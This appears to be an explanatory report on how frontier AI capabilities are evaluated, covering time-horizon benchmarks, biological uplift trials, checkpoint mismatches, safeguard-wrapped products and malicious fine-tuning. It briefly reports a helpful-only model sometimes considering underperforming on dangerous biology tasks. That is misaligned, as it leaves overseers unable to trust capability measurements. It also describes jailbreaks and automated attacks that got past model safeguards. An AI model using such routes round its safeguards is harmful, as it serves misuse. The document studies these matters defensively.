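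Training is one likely cause. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that passes its tests, but they have no such check for whether it chose a good research question, which may take months to find out. If so, a set made up only of checkable tasks would contain the kind of work on which models improve fastest. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks and was not surprised by the weak results, but said that much more work was needed.

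### Much shorter horizons inside companies

The day after the update, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam compared benchmark-based time horizons at 80% success with data OpenAI and Google had published on how models performed on real work inside the two companies. For matching models, Naam found that the benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, Naam gives a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply company figures of about 12 and 9 minutes.

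The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. METR did not measure it. Any error in the conversion carries over to the ratios, and the error is likely to be largest for the strongest models, where METR's own data was least reliable. This affects the size of the gap, but conversion error alone can't explain a factor of 33.

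The human times may also differ. METR times people who are new to a problem, whom it likens to a recent hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the code might take ten minutes to fix a fault that takes a newcomer two hours. If the companies base their figures on their own staff, the same work counts as a much shorter task, and a model that can do it gets a shorter horizon.

Naam also discusses an objection based on impossible tasks. METR removes broken tasks from its set, but real work includes requests that nobody could fulfil as written. Suppose 15% of the tasks at every length are like this. To reach 80% overall, a model has to solve 94% of the others. With b = 0.7, as in the earlier example, this cuts the 80% horizon to about a quarter of its original length. The 50% horizon would shrink much less, so a comparison at 80% is especially sensitive to flaws in the tasks.

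Naam also considers whether Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies that supplied the data. There is little public evidence on this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal material, most of which Anthropic redacted.

None of these replies removes the gap, and METR's own description of its tasks gives reason to expect one. METR calls the tasks much "cleaner" than real work and expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Naam's figures are strong evidence that a 27-hour horizon doesn't justify handing a model three days of a researcher's ordinary work, but weaker evidence against the trend. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, but that covers only four months at one company.

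How much the gap matters for safety depends on the type of danger. For automated AI research, results from real research work are closer to the capability that developers worry about, and a benchmark of tidy software tasks may overstate it. Much of hacking resembles METR's checkable tasks, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit has worked and try again if it hasn't. A model with a short time horizon on office work could therefore still have a long one on hacking.

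## Biological weapons tests from question sets to laboratory trials

A test can come close to real hacking because both happen on computers. Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work, which a chatbot cannot do, so the danger depends on how much a model would help the person doing that work. Developers nevertheless started with written questions. Researchers then ran larger experiments with people, and the results of the largest laboratory experiment were much less alarming than the question scores. By the time those results came out, newer models had replaced the ones tested.

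### Three question sets

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. About 1,270 of them concern biology, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), and the rest cover cybersecurity and chemistry. LAB-Bench, also from 2024, tests ordinary biology research skills, such as reading figures and finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

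The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closest to practical work. Its 279 questions cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, and 172 of them require images. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and the set excludes explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Question sets are quick to run, and nobody has to handle a pathogen. Speed matters because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, as Luca Righetti notes in a post for METR (2026). Companies also used the question sets as rule-out tests. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR says companies implicitly relied on low scores to justify releases. Once models stopped failing, the question sets could no longer be used this way.

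### Scores above the experts'

LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about faulty laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by experts with internet access. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties.

Experts average 22.1% on the VCT, and Anthropic considers a model's score notable if it reaches that level. Its recent models score more than twice as high:

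| Model | April 2026 card | September 2026 card, old software | September 2026 card, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | | 58% |

Before the September card, Anthropic updated the test software to support the reasoning settings of newer models, then compared the old and new versions. Opus 5 leads Mythos 5 by 3 points with the old software and trails it by 4 with the new. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which seems right because a score near 58% on 279 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. Differences this small also mean the test can no longer rank Anthropic's best models.

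It is unclear why the scores have levelled off just below 60%. The models may lack the remaining knowledge, or some of the official answers may be open to dispute. The experts' low average makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

High scores can also depend on the format of the questions. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to LAB-Bench, requires models to give open-ended answers and to work with files or find the relevant information themselves. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model.

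### What the questions leave out

Someone with the right answers still has to obtain materials, carry out each step by hand and recover when a step fails. A written question about a failed experiment already includes the relevant details, described in an expert's terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice those details first, and may not recognise bad advice.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop the VCT. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They therefore think that a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection against misuse.

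An uplift trial tests the person and the model together. It randomly assigns people to work with or without the model, so the two groups are similar on average. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports such a trial using computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The commentary *Novice Uplift?* notes that accuracy rose from about 5% to only 17%.

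Models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. An uplift trial tests the model and the user together, so a poor result may come from a weak model or from a user who doesn't know what to ask.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers blocked all known AI tools for the internet-only group.

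The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone took a four-hour course on using such models before learning which group they were in.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

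Hong and colleagues had preregistered success at all three core tasks as their main outcome. The figures for the individual tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
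| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant (P = 0.76). The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without, so two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

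None of the differences on individual tasks after the warm-up was significant either, though cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group did significantly better at cell culture (79.7% versus 62.5%, P = 0.025). This is only modest evidence of a benefit, because Hong and colleagues made several such comparisons and used one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage from AI.

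The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled all five. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

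### What the trial does and does not rule out

Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. That gain of 15 percentage points now looks unlikely. If the internet group's true success rate was about 6.6%, the top of the confidence interval corresponds to about 17% with AI, a gain of 11 points. But the predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25, is still within the interval. The forecasters' clearest error was that they underestimated how hard the tasks would be for both groups.

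The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from about 7% to 12%.

The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn typical novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It does not cover trained biologists, teams, or people who could spend more than 156 hours in the laboratory.

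Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the steps into one project, all of which made their work easier than an attacker's. But unlike an attacker, they could not study at home or ask another person for help. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results to estimate the worst-case risk from the best models.

### Mistakes that newer models no longer make

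The low success rate in DNA assembly at first seemed to show that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for this task. Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the requests as correct, but only 12 people succeeded.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Choosing materials and a method takes no manual skill, and conversation transcripts showed that the models had often given incorrect advice.

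The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 12 of 29, or 41%, compared with the 21% the original count implied. If better advice had led all 60 people to the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They expect that a trial with newer models could show more uplift, although someone who succeeded at DNA assembly would still have to complete the other core tasks.

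### How a laboratory trial ages

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. Four new leading models came out during the trial, according to the METR post, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Such delays are common in medical research on language models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication.

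The participants' habits also become outdated. In the summer of 2025, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs of an experiment. People with another year of experience might get more out of the same models, so repeating the trial with the same tasks could give a different result, whereas a fixed question set would give the same score. But more practice might not help, since neither heavier use of AI nor more image uploads predicted success in cell culture.

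Active Site intends to repeat the trial, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. Righetti, a senior author of the original trial, proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check the faster tests that companies run on each new model.

A laboratory trial doesn't necessarily cost more than a question set. This one cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT, but it took four people more than a year of focused work. Righetti adds that the six-month schedule only makes sense if a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

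Policymakers would also have to decide what a larger effect means for the risk of an attack. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic combines automated tests, uplift trials and expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. Its policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use them. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

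In April 2026, Anthropic defined CB-2 as significant help towards weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It acknowledged that, read literally, this definition already covered many models, because they made expert teams more productive in general. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold. Under the wording in the September card, a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace scarce expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to get from one of a few world-leading specialists. A model could therefore meet the literal April wording but not the September wording, without any change in its capability.

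Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview leaves out biology tests that the older Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated. It reports a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Size | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
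| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and no participant produced a complete protocol. The group using Opus 4.6 made more errors than the group using the older Opus 4.5. The difference could be due to chance, since each group had only ten people, or to the schedule, since the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to use its 16 hours. Small trials like this can miss a real difference between models or suggest one that isn't there.

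The red teaming also depends on few people. In April, more than a dozen experts rated Mythos Preview's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic treats that level as a sign of CB-1 capability. In September, two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

Because these exercises take time, Anthropic ran them on earlier helpful-only checkpoints. In April it used automated tests to argue that the earlier checkpoint was about as capable as the released model. Few other companies appear to run uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

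Anthropic says it is "hard to be confident" about whether a model passes CB-1. Many of the tests that gave clear numbers are saturated, so the company relies more on expert judgement. Even a clear gain in a controlled test would not show how much an attacker would benefit, because that also depends on laboratory skill and access to materials, which Anthropic finds difficult to quantify.

Anthropic has faced this problem since it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It gave that model stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training, though it had not shown that the model did. It has treated later models, including Mythos 5.1, as having CB-1 capabilities out of the same caution.

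The higher threshold is becoming harder to judge too. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. For Mythos 5.1, it ran an exercise with a harmless goal, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Five teams used the model, two with plant disease specialists and three with more general biologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With only five teams, this is weak evidence, but it suggests the model can make up for some missing expertise.

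Anthropic also plans to drop an automated test in which models design DNA fragments to get past DNA manufacturers' safety screening. It doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work in a laboratory. It had already raised its bar for "high concern" on that test from success with one pathogen in April to success with all ten in September.

### Precaution or overstatement

The Hong trial is the best evidence that question scores overstate the risk. Models that outscored experts on written tests gave novices no detectable help completing the core laboratory tasks. In Zhang's computer-based study, novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

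Precaution also hinders legitimate research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

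Precaution can be justified even if high scores don't predict an attack. Low scores used to be a reason to release models with ordinary safeguards. Models no longer score low, and one trial with older models and wide confidence intervals is not enough to replace that reason. Righetti also points out that safeguards can take months to develop, so a company that waited for a trial to find a large effect before developing them would be starting late.

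The trial partly supports the view that basic laboratory skills are a weak barrier. Without AI, 55% of the novices learned to keep cells alive, but only about 7% completed all three core tasks. More experienced users may be a greater concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Similarly, in Anthropic's red teaming, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors.

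High question scores therefore justify safeguards that a company can relax later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. They don't show that a model has crossed CB-1, which depends on what people can do with its help. The case for precaution before release is stronger for models with downloadable weights.

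## Model access when outside testers measure a different version

Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on checkpoints that predated the models it released, but it knew which version each result came from. Outside testers work with whatever version a company gives them, and their readers often know only the model's name. A score can be repeatable and accurate for one version while people use it to judge another.

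### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, testers published hacking results for an early internal checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview and for the version that went to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports roughly 50 initial partners. Epoch AI concluded that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability and that the April version was much stronger.

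AISI used an earlier checkpoint for its April report. Microsoft used what it called an "early snapshot" for CTI-REALM, a test of defensive skill in which models turn reports about attackers into rules for detecting them. METR listed its time-horizon estimate in May under the name "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". It is unclear from these labels whether all three tested the same checkpoint. Epoch AI attributes the ExploitBench results and AISI's later results to the April version.

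AISI's first results gave little reason to think that Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, one more time than GPT-5.5, and neither model completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system. AISI then tested the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones twice as often as the first checkpoint and was the only model to complete Cooling Tower.

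The newer checkpoint completed each range three more times than the earlier one, and the two results together are fairly good evidence of a real difference. Assuming AISI also gave the earlier checkpoint ten attempts at Cooling Tower, equally capable checkpoints would produce a combined difference this large in the newer one's favour only about 3% of the time. The April version also scores higher than GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, which draws on several other benchmarks.

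Epoch AI points out that some people who thought the two models were equally capable may have been right, because they were describing the early version. But they were wrong to apply that comparison to the version Anthropic's partners were using. AISI's April report gave only the model's name, so its readers could not have known that a stronger checkpoint existed.

### Why outsiders test early versions

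METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, because it has to set up access, choose a scaffold, rerun failed attempts and check for cheating. If a developer finishes a model shortly before launch, anyone who wants to report by launch day has to start testing an unfinished version.

Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. Wang and colleagues packaged ExploitGym in containers so that others could reproduce it, but companies arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments. The containers preserve only the test environment, so a tester who wanted to repeat the Mythos Preview result would still need Anthropic to provide the same version of the model.

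When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it again had early checkpoints. AISI judged Mythos 5 similar to Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Both completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, but Mythos 5 did not complete Cooling Tower. No model finished Doing Life, a new range with basic defences such as antivirus software. Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, although Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average.

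Anthropic's own tests, which used the final version, show a clearer improvement. In tests on known flaws in Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. AISI may have seen less progress because it tested early checkpoints, but the different tasks and the small number of attempts could also explain it. Finding out would require running the final version on AISI's ranges. Because Anthropic uses outside testers' findings in its launch decisions, an early checkpoint that underperforms could make a launch look safer than it is.

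### One model sold as two products

Even after launch, outsiders may not be able to test a model's full capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5 is available to the public, with classifiers that screen for hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and work on building frontier AI systems. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners.

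When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the result depends on how the user reaches the model. Anthropic's apps send the request to the newest Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and notify the user. The API, which most automated tests would use, blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have an Opus model answer instead. Some other Anthropic products always switch to Opus.

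A test that measured Mythos 5's skill could therefore measure something else when sent through Fable 5, even if its results are repeatable. If the interface blocks the request, a failure shows that the classifier worked. If Opus 4.8 takes over, the score partly reflects Opus 4.8's skill.

On ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Attempts could last up to 300 turns, so most of the work would normally come after that point. Anthropic found that its classifiers consistently reacted to all its hacking tests, and it describes Fable 5's performance on such tasks as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. It therefore published no separate hacking scores for Fable 5.

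The size of the resulting error depends on the test:

| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing a described flaw | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz: finding any memory-safety crash | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| ExploitBench: average steps reached, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Firefox: building a full working attack | 88.4% | 8.8% |

On CyberGym, which is close to saturation, an evaluator might not notice that another model had answered. On the Firefox test, the switch would cut the success rate from almost nine in ten to less than one in ten. The public version's actual scores could be even lower, because Opus 4.8 has its own hacking safeguards, which Anthropic turned off for at least the ExploitBench comparison.

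A public score can also change while the model's weights and the test stay the same. Suppose the full model solves 80% of a set of tasks, the substitute solves 40%, and the classifier flags a share q of the tasks at the start. If the substitute handles every flagged task, and the flagged tasks are no harder than the rest, the expected score is

S = (1 − q) × 80% + q × 40%.

In an invented example, the score is 60% when the classifier flags half the tasks and rises to 76% if the company loosens the classifier so that it flags only a tenth. Companies do adjust their safeguards. Two days after launch, Anthropic revised the Fable 5 system card because it had changed how the safeguard for frontier AI development behaved, and it later loosened the model's biology safeguards. Since flagged requests go to the newest Opus model, each new Opus release can also raise the score.

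### Questions that a public test can answer

The public product is the right thing to test when the question is what an ordinary customer can do with Fable 5. The tester should count blocked and redirected requests in the result, because customers would face them too. The tester also needs tasks that the model can do without safeguards, since otherwise a failure might reflect a lack of skill rather than the effect of the safeguards.

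To test its safeguards, Anthropic chose hacking tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, then had an automated attacker try to get several models to do them. The attacker, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards. With Fable 5, it succeeded on 5%. Because Fable 5 has stronger underlying skills than either Opus model, the drop is good evidence that its safeguards were working.

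That evidence holds only against the attacks people have tried. AISI tested the final safeguards and, within a few hours, found a jailbreak that got answers to individual hacking questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole attack. AISI was still working on the method when Anthropic published these findings.

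Some of the safeguard tests also used a different model. In a public contest with about 100,000 attempts, participants attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with protections similar to Fable 5's. They found two jailbreaks for particular tasks but no universal ones. Part of the protection monitors a model's internal activity and has to be trained separately for each model, so Anthropic cautions that the two systems were not identical. A private contest on Fable 5 itself produced no jailbreaks but received only 2,000 submissions.

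None of these results apply to someone who gets the model without its safeguards. A thief who copied the weights could run them without Anthropic's classifiers or the switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic thinks a determined attempt by a highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biology capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

Vetted users also work with fewer restrictions. In June, Anthropic began extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. Testers can learn little from the public product about what a dishonest employee at one of them could do. For both risks, the relevant configuration is Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, which Anthropic used for the hacking scores in its system card. An outside tester who can only buy access to Fable 5 cannot check those scores.

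### Helpful-only versions and further training

Switching off classifiers does not remove the refusals that a model learned in training. To remove those, developers make a separate helpful-only version, which may differ from the released model in other ways. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version in its biology red teaming, its uplift trials and its automated tests for the lower weapons threshold. Anthropic had no direct comparison between that version and the final model but expected the relevant capabilities to be broadly similar.

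This expectation is reasonable if little changed late in training, but the two Mythos Preview checkpoints show that it can fail. The helpful-only version also sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic saw this on only a small fraction of tasks and judged that it did not significantly affect the conclusions. Anthropic's automated tests for the higher threshold and the crop-disease exercise used the final model because refusals were not a problem there.

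Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its refusals and also train it further on the dangerous task itself, and the developer cannot take the weights back or add a classifier later. A misuse test of a downloadable model therefore needs to measure what a capable attacker could turn the model into, rather than the configuration that was released.

OpenAI tried to answer this for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In a study published with the release, its researchers trained a model to be as dangerous as they could make it, which they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, while it had access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag exercises in a setting where it could write and run code.

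Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capability available to the public, but it did not do so substantially. OpenAI cited these results as one reason for releasing the models.

The design is much stronger than testing gpt-oss as released, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods or its knowledge of the model. But it gives only a lower bound on what the weights could do. An attacker can apply later training methods and scaffolds to the same weights, so the result needs a date, like any other test used to rule out a capability. The test could also overstate hacking ability, since a model trained on capture-the-flag exercises may improve more at the exercises than at real attacks.

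OpenAI's two comparisons are also dated, because they show where gpt-oss stood relative to o3 and the open models of August 2025. As open models improve, a new model may add little to what people can already download and still be far more dangerous than gpt-oss was. Evaluators therefore have to compare each new model with a fixed level of capability as well as with other models.

### Withdrawn models and missing records

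An outside tester cannot repeat an old score after the developer withdraws the model. METR had this problem with several older models when it revised its time-horizon tasks, and the same may happen with Mythos Preview. LLM Reference's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an entry in an online model directory, reports that Anthropic plans to retire the model now that Mythos 5 has replaced it. As of June, Anthropic had not published a retirement date.

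The early checkpoint is even harder to recover than a retired product because Anthropic never sold it. If an analyst later suspects that some "Mythos Preview" scores came from the wrong version, the only outside evidence will be the testers' records. Anthropic could still rerun both checkpoints if it kept them, so withdrawing a model does not always destroy the evidence, but the developer then controls that evidence.

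Downloadable models are better in this respect. A tester who has saved the weights and the software can rerun an old evaluation years later.

### How far academic tests lag behind

Poor records of model versions are common in academic research too. *Frontier Lag* looked for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested named language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding, education and science. It found 18,574 among 112,303 search results. A DeepSeek model read the abstracts, and full texts where available, and the researchers checked its output against a sample that two people had labelled.

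For each paper, the audit compared the most capable model tested with the best model publicly available at the time of the test. It measured the difference on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at 150 on this scale, and only differences between models have meaning. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, a gap of 7.9 points.

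In the 12,668 papers for which the audit could calculate a gap, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best one available. The leading models improved by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so 10.45 points is roughly ten months of progress. The gap widened by about 4 points with each publication year.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text stated when the researchers ran their tests. For the rest, the audit assumed a date 180 days before publication, and the answer depends heavily on that guess:

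| Assumption about the test date | Median gap |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication | 14.84 points |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 points |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 points |
| Only papers that state the date (746 papers) | 3.52 points |

The first three rows still use the stated date where a paper gave one. The last row involves no guessing, but it may not represent the rest because medical papers, for instance, were much more likely than coding papers to state a date. A typical lag of about three months fits the direct evidence as well as ten months fits the headline estimate.

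Vague model names add to the uncertainty. Many papers named the model they tested only as "ChatGPT", which the audit treated as a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When the audit instead allowed for later ChatGPT models, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

The papers reported other parts of the configuration no better. Of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated in the full text whether it was on, and only 2.2% did so in the abstract. Yet the audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. Someone who reads only the abstract cannot tell that "AI" meant, say, a cheap model with reasoning turned off.

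The audit cannot show that any paper's conclusion was wrong, because it did not repeat any experiments with a newer model. It also does not show why researchers chose older models, although cost, access and slow publication are all plausible reasons. It found no clear sign that papers with negative findings used especially outdated models. The audit covers applied research in general, so its median does not describe the dangerous capability tests that companies and government institutes run before a release.

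As a remedy, the audit proposes a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Three core items apply most widely:

- the exact version of the model;
- the level of capability the paper makes claims about, which should match the model tested;
- whether reasoning was on or off, if the model has such a mode.

The audit recommends that authors report details such as the test date, access tier, tools and scaffold where they matter, which would take about two sentences in most papers. It also recommends that journals require these details and that funders pay for access to current models.

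Such a rule would have helped readers of AISI's April report, provided that "exact version" included the checkpoint. It would not be enough for a hacking test run through Fable 5, because an evaluator could correctly name the product and state that reasoning was on even if Opus 4.8 handled most of the attempts. For products like this, evaluators also need to report how many attempts the safeguards blocked or passed to another model.

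## Anthropic's AI research threshold and the move from scores to judgement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated AI research as well as the two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. By April 2026 Anthropic's models had passed nearly all the tests the company had built for the AI research threshold. The company now relies mainly on judgement and keeps much of the evidence private.

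### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It wants the threshold to trigger early in that loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. Under version 3.1 of the policy, from April 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one.

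Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward the threshold. A company can also speed up by hiring researchers or buying chips, but neither starts the feedback loop. Anthropic therefore has to establish both how fast its models are improving and why, and no set of test tasks can show why.

### Research tasks as rule-out tests

Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic gave its models a set of automated research tasks. It reasoned that a model couldn't speed up research much without the skills these tasks test, so failing them was evidence that the model was below the threshold. For most tasks, Anthropic equated certain scores with a number of hours of skilled human work. The table shows the tasks Anthropic still reports.

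| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, a small program for an AI chip | 252× | 190× | 399× | 200× = 8 hours, 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up language-model training | 17× | 34× | 52× | Above 4× = 4–8 hours |
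| Training a four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | Above 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler for a new language | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |
| Internal test suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

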